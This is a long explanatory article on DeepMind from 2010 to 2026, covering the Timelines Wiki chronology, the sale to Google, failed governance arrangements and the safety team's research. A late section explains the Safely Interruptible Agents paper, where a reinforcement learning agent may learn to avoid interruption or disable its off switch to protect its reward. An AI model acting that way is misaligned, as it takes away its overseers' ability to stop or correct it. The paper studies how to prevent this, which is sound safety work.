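# DeepMind from 2010 to 2026: the Timelines Wiki chronology, the sale to Google, the safety team and the fate of early governance promises

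## What the Timelines Wiki page records, from the founding in 2010 to June 2019

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it has been called Google DeepMind since it merged with another Google laboratory in 2023. It makes the Gemini family of language models. Outside the industry it is best known for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

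The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Most AI programs of the time did one thing each, such as recognising photographs or translating text. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, the journalist Hal Hodson describes AGI as a still hypothetical program that could do all of that and also write novels, devise investment strategies and manage an electricity grid. DeepMind and Google argued for years over who would control AGI if DeepMind built it.

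Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* is a convenient record of the company's first decade. The wiki publishes dated, footnoted chronologies of organisations and subjects. Sebastián Sánchez (2018) wrote the first version of the timeline, dated 8 February 2018. The EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists it as a reference in its entry on DeepMind, so people interested in AI risk come across it.

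The timeline opens with a short table of periods, which describes DeepMind as an obscure start-up until 2014, part of Google after that, and famous from 2016. It then gives counts of mentions of DeepMind and its founders in Google Scholar and books, Google searches for them, and views of their Wikipedia pages. The main part is a list of 71 dated rows with 158 footnotes, and 48 of the rows cover 2016 to 2018. The wiki's edit history shows that an editor filled in many of the rows from press articles retrieved in May and June 2019. The last row, from June 2019, reports a forecast by Dominic King, DeepMind's medical director, that AI could soon help in predictive medicine. Editors updated the counts in 2021 but added no events. Copies of the page from January and June 2026 have the same rows, so the chronology was seven years out of date as of June 2026.

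### The founding and the first investors

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). Suleyman was a childhood friend. Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, had helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s and written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Hassabis and Legg met at UCL in 2009, the year Legg gave a lecture on how a superintelligent machine could be dangerous. The timeline has two rows on the years before the founding, both about Hassabis's degrees, and does not mention that Legg came to the project already worried about where it might lead.

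Hassabis first showed the company's name in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to Hodson, he gave the talk mostly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Hassabis argued in the talk that AI researchers should turn the brain's general learning methods into software, rather than write out the rules of thought by hand or copy the brain's wiring. This was a plan for one general-purpose learner, and it matched the mission the company later repeated often, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

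According to Hodson, Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The timeline's row for February 2011 lists an undisclosed sum from Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, and Horizons Ventures, the firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. It leaves out two other early backers who matter for the safety story: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also advised DeepMind, and Elon Musk. The timeline does quote Musk's warning from November 2014 that only people with "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could appreciate how fast AI was moving, but it doesn't mention that his own exposure came from being an investor.

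The timeline puts the founding in September 2010, while Hodson gives the official date as 15 November. The founders incorporated the company some weeks before the date they treat as its founding, so September is probably the month of incorporation.

### Atari, AlphaGo and AlphaFold

DeepMind's first well-known result was a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The Atari program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, a neural network (layers of simple computing units whose connections change with training) estimated how many points would eventually follow. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It then corrected that estimate towards the points it had just won plus its highest estimate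 for the next screen. DeepMind showed the method on a few games in December 2013 and on 49 games in February 2015. It did not have to write new code for each game, which appealed to people who wanted a general learner. Hodson cautions, however, that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out blocks, moving the bat slightly higher on the screen was enough to make the trained program fail.

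Go was harder because it has far too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. Its policy network gave each possible next move a probability. DeepMind trained this network first to imitate some 30 million moves from human games and then to improve by playing against itself. The value network predicted the winner from a board position. During a game, a tree search explored mainly the moves that the policy network rated as likely. It scored the positions it reached using the value network and quick simulated play to the end of the game. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. According to Hodson, the win over Lee came about a decade earlier than experts had predicted. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, learned without any human games and beat the older program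 in all 100 games they played.

DeepMind moved into biology with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict these shapes from the sequence of the chain alone, and judges compare the predictions with laboratory results. AlphaFold clearly won in December 2018, with the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins, but much of the problem remained unsolved. A new version came close to laboratory accuracy in the 2020 contest, and one of the judges then called the problem "largely solved". The timeline ends before that contest, so its row on AlphaFold describes the earlier, weaker version.

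### How far to trust the timeline

The timeline is useful as a list of announcements, and most of its dates are accurate. It has some trivial errors, such as a row dated "Kuly 10" and a February 2015 row placed after the one for October 2015. A more serious mistake is in the Atari row, where the program is described as learning "simply by watching" the games "being played", which would be imitation. The program learned by playing the games itself, which is what makes it an example of reinforcement learning.

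The page also has odd gaps. The match against Lee Sedol, which made DeepMind famous, has no dated row and appears only in the opening table of periods, while the less famous match against Fan Hui has its own row.

The table of Google Scholar results also needs careful reading. It lists 3,670 works mentioning "Mustafa Suleyman" in 2010, against 97 for "DeepMind" and 17 for "Demis Hassabis". Researchers hardly knew of Suleyman in 2010, so nearly all of those 3,670 must refer to other people with the same name. The counts for DeepMind (97 in 2010, 5,540 in 2020) and AlphaGo (110 in 2015, 4,120 in 2020) are a better guide to the company's rise, though most of the 97 must also be false matches, since the company barely existed in 2010.

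The timeline's omissions matter more than its mistakes for understanding who controlled DeepMind. The row on the January 2014 sale gives the price as £400 million and describes the deal as Google's largest European acquisition to date, but omits the ethics board that Google agreed to set up as part of the deal. The only trace of that board is in a footnote to the October 2017 launch of a research group called DeepMind Ethics & Society. One of the articles cited there has the headline "DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret". The editor cited this article but did not add a row about the secret group.

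The timeline also gives DeepMind's revenue, which rose 35%, from £40.3 million in 2016 to £54.4 million in 2017. It leaves out the company's losses, although the article it cites is about them, as the headline shows. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, spent £200 million on staff alone, and earned its £54 million by billing other companies in Alphabet, the holding company that has owned both Google and DeepMind since 2015. DeepMind depended on its owner's money, which left it in a weak position in any argument about control. A reader who saw only the revenue could mistake it for a growing business with some independence.

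The timeline also gives few staff numbers. It records about 75 employees in December 2013 and about 700 in March 2019, and it still lists 700 under the label "Present time", although Google DeepMind had around 6,000 people by 2025. It includes several of the safety team's papers but not the team's size, so readers cannot tell from it whether safety work kept pace with the rest of the company.

### DeepMind Health and its review panel

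The timeline covers one governance story from beginning to end. Its four rows labeled "Controversy" all concern DeepMind Health, the unit Suleyman led, which worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses. It was first used to detect acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that has few early symptoms and affects 13% to 18% of people admitted to hospital. Streams used a standard NHS formula to pick up warning signs in blood tests, then sent an alert to a clinician's phone. It used no AI at that stage, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) pointed out, although the timeline's opening table suggests that DeepMind's AI went into its NHS apps.

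DeepMind needed patient records to build and test the app. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals, signed an agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. The agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records that identified the patients and went back five years. The records could show whether someone had HIV, had suffered from depression or had had an abortion. *New Scientist* obtained the agreement in April 2016. In May 2017 Sky News published a leaked letter in which Fiona Caldicott, the government's adviser on patient data, judged that the transfer had an "inappropriate legal basis".

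On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients that a test would use their data (*Royal Free*, 2017). The ICO's formal record, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), also attributes the failure to the trust and not to DeepMind. The law treated the hospital as the data controller, which decides what happens to the records, and DeepMind as a processor acting on the hospital's instructions. The ICO required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, set out how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. It imposed no fine, and Streams could keep using the data, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ICO investigation into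 the Royal Free's use of patient data*. The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, found in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful but needed some improvements.

DeepMind escaped legal blame, but in its response to the ruling it admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had thought too little about its accountability to patients and the public. It wrote, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

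DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel together with DeepMind Health in February 2016. The panel had nine members, including its chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense. The company's only condition was that they publish a report every year. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

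The panel's first report came out two days after the ICO's ruling. It criticised the original agreement for a lack of clarity but found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts, according to IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) also quotes the panel as finding that, as far as it could tell, the unit did not share its data with Google. But the panel found that the work could be undermined if the public suspected the unit of sharing data with Google, or of planning to do so one day.

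The timeline's row on the second report, from June 2018, covers the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's warning that DeepMind Health might come to "exert excessive monopoly power". The row describes this as a worry that DeepMind would control every other company's access to hospital data. That explanation probably comes from the press article in the footnote, because the panel wrote about a more common problem with software companies, which often lock customers into systems that are hard to replace. It did not want hospitals to be stuck with DeepMind when it was no longer good value. The panel was encouraged by DeepMind's steps to prevent this, such as adopting open standards and planning parts of Streams as modules that a hospital could swap out.

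The timeline omits another passage of the same report that has held up much better. The panel asked how DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet ordered it to break its promises, or if a new chief executive dropped them. Much of what the panel admired went beyond what the law required, so the law would not preserve it. The panel recommended that the company find ways to keep its public commitments in force even if its leadership changed or its owners decided otherwise.

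King (2018) thanked the reviewers in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* and promised work on the business model, legal clarity, data governance and engagement with patients. The response contained no measure that would bind Alphabet.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health into its own new health division. The timeline wrongly records the unit as moving to "the holding company". Alphabet already owned the unit, but Google would now run it. Partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind responded that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would move without the hospital's consent, and that a Google-run Streams still could not feed patient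 data into other Google products. This is a fair point about the data, but it does not resolve the panel's question, because a promise that had depended on DeepMind running the service now depended on Google.

The timeline's last entry on this subject, from April 2019, records that Google disbanded "the advisory board for DeepMind Health", which was the Independent Review Panel under another name. The timeline has no row for the panel's creation or first report, so a reader could easily miss that the reviewers of June 2018 and the board of April 2019 were the same people.

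Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly complained that outsiders use panels of this kind for their own ends. The worry is reasonable, because members who have signed no confidentiality agreement can embarrass a company whenever they like, and an independent critic gets more attention than a satisfied one. Suleyman had knowingly accepted this risk. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the company had picked people "who could be angry and critical" because that would make it better. On this view, a panel that never criticised would be worthless, and its criticism is not evidence of bad faith.

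The health panel's conduct gives Brin's complaint little support. Its members were unpaid at first but later agreed to a fee of £6,157 a year. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. In 2018 they complained that nobody could tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money, but added that they did not believe it had a hidden agenda. Huppert told a Bloomberg reporter that DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall" (Kahn, 2018, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*).

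Mike Bracken resigned from the panel in December 2017 over concerns that it was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked whether members could have the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and Huppert argued that the freedom to speak openly was a more radical arrangement than a directorship. The panel's 2018 report mentions Bracken only in a list of members whom new reviewers would replace. It also shows that DeepMind's head of applied AI, a post that Suleyman held, made the final decision on those replacements. The reviewers could publish whatever they found, but they had no vote on the transfer to Google and could not delay it.

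## The sale to Google and the failed attempts at outside oversight, 2013 to 2021

The health reviewers could criticise DeepMind but had no power over its owner, Google. The founders had sought such power when they sold the company in January 2014, and they kept trying until 2021, without success. The fullest account of those years is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis excerpted in *Colossus* magazine and *The Wall Street Journal*. Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby at length, as The Critic noted in a review, and the book relies heavily on interviews with the founders, so its version of the private talks is mostly theirs.

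### The rival bids and the price

DeepMind sold because it was short of money and computing power. According to Mallaby, Thiel had decided by late 2012 against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked spending so much time on fundraising. Musk may have sparked Google's interest by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive.

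Mallaby reports that Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, and Hassabis refused. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He made oversight a condition of the deal, but it does not seem to have determined his choice of buyer.

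The price is uncertain because Google confirmed the purchase but would not say what it had paid. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes the original report by the news site Re/code, which gave $400 million. Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* reports both that figure and one of more than $500 million from The Information. Later accounts go up to $650 million. Part of the variation is probably due to confusion between pounds and dollars. The £400 million in the Timelines Wiki row was worth about $660 million at the time, and someone could easily have misreported it as $400 million. The Information's figure also fits the higher price.

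Even the lowest figure comes to more than $5 million for each of DeepMind's roughly 75 employees. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent. Those employees could resign, which helps explain how such a small company could set conditions for Google.

### What the founders obtained

The founders secured an ethics board, a ban on using DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance, and a guarantee that the company would stay in London. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the sale contract, and the evidence is better for some of these terms than for others.

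The ethics board is the best documented of the three terms. The Information disclosed it in January 2014, and Hassabis confirmed it later that year in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which 9to5Google reported in *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The only public evidence for the other two terms comes from leaks and the founders' later interviews. The London promise is easy to check, since DeepMind still has its headquarters there. The weapons ban is harder to assess without its wording. It might have covered everything DeepMind would ever make or only what it had in 2014, and it might have bound Google permanently or for a few years. Google published a similar exclusion for all its AI in 2018 but dropped it in 2025.

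Hodson's 2019 article in *1843* reported a fourth term, which would matter more than the others if it works as described. According to a person familiar with the deal, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* quotes the main passage. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Hodson's source insisted that the concession was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Nobody outside knew who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

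Other outlets repeated the story, including Futurism, which described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team. All of them retold Hodson's article, so the claim still depends on one anonymous source.

Hodson's account of the contract has some indirect support. In October 2017 Suleyman told *Wired UK* that the internal ethics board dealt with questions about AGI, which he described as a problem for the next 10 to 30 years. A board set up under the contract Hodson describes would have had that job. But that contract also had a large gap, because the board's power would begin only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI. Until then, Google could sell or deploy its systems without asking the board. A company that profits from a system also has a reason to say that it isn't AGI yet. The founders soon began asking for much more, which suggests that they did not think the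 agreement was enough.

### The ethics board after the sale

DeepMind never said who was on the board. The one meeting that outsiders know much about took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans, and the meeting ended without agreement. That December Musk co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, and Hoffman was among its first backers. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two had come as invited advisers and then used what they heard to set up a competitor.

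Musk gives a different account. Testifying in April 2026 in a lawsuit over OpenAI's history, he traced OpenAI to an argument with Page in 2015. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, according to Fortune (2026). Musk told the jury that this was why OpenAI exists. Both Musk and Hassabis have a stake in their accounts, since Musk was suing OpenAI and wanted to show that he had founded it for the public good, and Hassabis's version makes Hassabis the injured party. Both accounts could still be true, because Musk could have quarrelled with Page about the danger and also learned at SpaceX how far DeepMind had got.

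In either case, the board had a basic design problem. DeepMind wanted outsiders who understood AI and had enough standing to stand up to Google, but in 2015 some such people were also rich enough to start a rival, and nothing stopped them from doing so.

In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis said publicly that the board was "progressing very well", according to a later article in *The Guardian*. That spring he told *MIT Technology Review* that the board members' names would probably come out "shortly". The magazine's profile, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describes an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and Hassabis's hope of also convening an outside board shared by several companies. He did not think DeepMind needed ethical advice on its experiments yet. "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about,"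 he said, and the point for now was "getting everyone up to speed".

"Progressing very well" hardly describes a board that had met once and lost two participants to a competitor, so the most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant a new board. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), drawing on *The Guardian*, dates the board's first meeting to early 2016, well after the SpaceX meeting, and the philosophers and lawyers in the magazine profile don't sound like Musk and Hoffman. DeepMind may have replaced its famous outsiders with a lower-profile group that it picked itself. But the names did not come out shortly. In October 2017 both the membership and the subjects of discussion were still secret, and DeepMind has never pointed to a decision that this board made or changed.

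### DeepMind Ethics & Society and Google's external council

On 4 October 2017, DeepMind launched a research group called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Verity Harding, a former head of public policy for Google in Europe, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, led the group. It started with a staff of eight, which DeepMind planned to triple within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that it had six independent fellows and nine partner institutions. It would study subjects such as algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons, and publish all its research.

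The group was far more transparent than the secret ethics board, but it had no authority over DeepMind, while the board supposedly had a great deal. The group studied AI's effects on society at large, and Quartz found no indication that it would examine DeepMind's own work.

Google made its own attempt in the spring of 2019, when it created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Staff had protested the year before against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI on drone footage, and the company wanted to avoid a similar backlash, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects including authoritarian states' use of AI and whether Google should take on military work. One appointment caused uproar because of the member's views on LGBTQ rights.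 Another member resigned, employees pressed for change, and Google cancelled the council after barely more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

The council had only an advisory role and four meetings a year, so it could hardly have supervised Google even if it had survived. Its quick end showed that Google could abolish an outside body as easily as it had created one. DeepMind's founders had by then spent several years trying to get an arrangement that Google could not undo.

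### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders wanted it to become a separate company within Alphabet, with much more independence than the others. The talks began after Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, and DeepMind's code name for the attempt was Project Mario.

The founders' central proposal was the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board voted by simple majority, a decision would need five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could outvote the other without at least two of the independents. The founders therefore wanted to give outsiders the deciding votes rather than take control themselves. The ethics board had been supposed to give outsiders that role for AGI, and the 3-3-3 board would do so for the company as a whole.

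The talks produced a term sheet in 2016, an outline of a deal that usually isn't binding until it becomes a contract. Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection was reasonable, because Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and was covering its losses, and a board that Google did not control could have refused to share whatever DeepMind invented. DeepMind's contributions to products were still modest. 9to5Google's examples from 2019 are energy management in data centres and a feature that adjusts the brightness of Android phones. Pichai's objection looks stronger now that Google's main AI product, Gemini, comes from DeepMind.

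The founders also planned to raise $5 billion in outside money to make DeepMind independent, and Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it. Hassabis had been angry with Hoffman after SpaceX, so the founders must have wanted the money badly. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to give DeepMind its independence. But Alphabet owned the company and did not have to sell at any price. Outside money could help mainly as a threat, because it would give the founders and their best researchers somewhere to go if they left.

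In June 2017 the founders told their staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a legal form they had made up. The company would have no shares, pay no dividends, and have a duty to follow a charter. Directors of an ordinary company run it for the benefit of its shareholders, who can replace them or sell their shares to someone else. DeepMind's directors would serve the charter instead, with no owner to demand profits and no shares for a buyer to acquire. The protection this gave would depend on who could amend the charter, who could enforce it, and who funded the company, since it could not raise money by selling shares.

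A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for $15 billion in funding over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year on average. That is roughly four times what DeepMind lost in 2017. At that rate of spending, the $5 billion the founders had hoped to raise would have lasted a little over three years. On paper, this was the closest they came to an independent DeepMind that could afford its research. This plan collapsed too, and in late 2019 Suleyman, who had pushed harder than anyone else at DeepMind for an ethics and safety board, announced that he was leaving for a policy job at Google.

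Employees did not learn until 2021 that the plan had failed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May that Google had called off the talks in late April. Singh (2021) summarises the report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* DeepMind's managers had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, but got none of them. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work, whereas in 2014 the founders had wanted an ethics board to keep a check on Google.

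The *Journal*'s report appeared five years before Mallaby's book, and Hodson had described the struggle over control in 2019, so the outline does not depend on what the founders told their biographer. The details are less certain, especially the term sheets and the sums in them, because neither side has published the documents.

### Hassabis's verdict and the case against it

Hassabis has since concluded that the governance structures would not have worked, and that he can do more for safety with influence inside Google. He has said, "Safety isn't about governance structures." He has also described taking the energy that went into a "trustless negotiation" and using it for "creating real trust". By "trustless" he means that a contract binds both sides, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.

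Much supports this view. The SpaceX meeting helped to produce a competitor, and Google's external council ended before it ever met. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board's formal power counted for little when employees and investors sided with Altman. An independent DeepMind would also have had to find billions of dollars a year. Axios suggests that Google's ownership, which Hassabis could not escape, may now be his biggest advantage, because Google's cash has let DeepMind do long-term research with less worry about revenue. A laboratory that has to please new investors every year might well take more risks.

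However, DeepMind never had a properly built structure, so the failures don't show that one would have failed. The 3-3-3 board never met, and the global interest company was never formed. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* counts Google's external council among the failures but treats such boards as a design problem with better and worse solutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, makes binding decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, so in at least one case a governance structure at DeepMind seems to have mattered for safety.

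Hassabis himself seems to want structures for the industry as a whole. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for a body within the US government that would test the most advanced models and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. A public regulator has powers that a company's own board lacks, so this does not flatly contradict relying on goodwill inside Google. But it is hard to see why goodwill should be enough there if it is not enough between companies.

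The most damaging argument against Hassabis concerns what happens when his influence conflicts with a serious commercial or political interest. The researcher Andreas Kirsch made it that July, in remarks collected in the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Kirsch summed up the ethics board as "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned", and called Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon the "litmus test" of choosing trust over governance. The post adds that if Google's leadership overruled Hassabis on the contract, his strategy of steering the company from within was failing. If nobody overruled him, he went along with something that his own conditions for selling DeepMind were meant to prevent. A written veto could also have failed, but outsiders could have seen Google break it. With private influence, they cannot tell whether Hassabis tried to use it and failed or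 never tried.

This kind of influence also belongs to one person. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Even someone who trusts him completely has to ask who comes next, as the health panel did about DeepMind Health in 2018. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Any trust he had built with Google's leaders could not be passed on to his successor by contract.

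## The safety team and its research, 2016 to 2026

DeepMind has had a technical safety team since 2016. Unlike DeepMind Ethics & Society, the team works on the AI systems themselves and develops methods to stop advanced ones from doing severe harm. If Hassabis is right that safety depends on influence inside Google, that influence should be visible in the team's work.

### Leaders and size

Legg was the founder most involved in safety. Jan Leike led much of the early research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. He left for OpenAI in 2021. In 2024 he resigned, publicly complaining that OpenAI had put products before safety, and joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, and by 2024 he had joined the British government's AI Safety Institute.

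In May 2022 DeepMind had two safety groups, both of which were hiring (Shah and Irving, 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*). The Alignment Team ran many small projects, and the Scalable Alignment Team ran a few larger ones on the company's strongest language models. They later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah now leads. In 2024 that team was part of a wider safety organisation under Anca Dragan, which also had a group for the safety of current Gemini models. Dragan has since become co-lead of Gemini's post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

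The team has never published a regular headcount. The best figure comes from a reply to a reader's question about *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the August 2024 summary by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024). The reply gave 30 to 50 people as a defensible range, depending on who counted as a member, and excluded those who worked on the safety of present-day products. The summary reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in 2024 up to that point. Combined with the headcount range, this growth implies that the team had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

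| Date | Safety team | Whole company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2013 | No team yet | About 75 |
| March 2019 | No figure | About 700 |
| Start of 2023 | 16 to 26, worked back from later figures | No figure |
| August 2024 | 30 to 50 | No figure |
| 2025 | No figure from the team | About 6,000 |
| July 2026 | No figure | No figure |

An outside count of the field in 2025 also put the team at 30 people, but its compiler inferred that number partly from publications, so it adds little evidence.

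The safety team grew faster than the company for at least part of this period. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the firm Zeki Data that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. It is unknown whether the safety team continued to grow faster than the company after August 2024. Shah told Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, that Google DeepMind was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. If the team still had 30 to 50 people in 2025, it made up less than 1% of the company.

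### Safely interruptible agents

The team's first well-known paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), was about the off switch. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. The robot loses its reward whenever this happens, so it may learn to stay inside, although its owners only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead, for the same reason.

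Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as the operator overriding the agent's choice of action. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on a detail of how it learns.

Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program, and Sarsa are two standard ways to do reinforcement learning. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, but they correct it towards different targets:

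- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ that the agent actually takes

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose carrying boxes is worth 10 once the robot is outside, a forced return is worth 0, and staying indoors is worth 7. The operator interrupts half of the trips, and γ is 1. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 10, because the best action there is still worth 10 however often the operator prevents it. Sarsa averages over what actually happens and gets 5, so it learns to stay indoors. A simple fix is to update Sarsa on the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced.

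The proof covers only what the agent learns in the long run, in a world with a finite number of situations, and requires the operator to leave the agent enough freedom to keep exploring. It also assumes that the interruption overrides the agent's action from outside. If rain instead destroyed the boxes, Q-learning would learn to avoid rain like any other cause of lost reward. Timelines Wiki therefore overstates the result by calling it a guarantee that a machine will not learn to resist human intervention. The result also doesn't carry over easily to current language models, because developers mostly train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model actually took.

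### Learning from human preferences

The team's most influential paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown et al., 2017), came a year later. It dealt with training agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a good score. A backflip, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. The paper was a collaboration with OpenAI, and its co-authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Legg.

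The method repeats three steps. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each moment of behaviour a score that fits the person's choices. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total score, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

To fit the reward model, the researchers needed a rule that connects scores to choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

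P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With summed rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer would not distort the scores too much.

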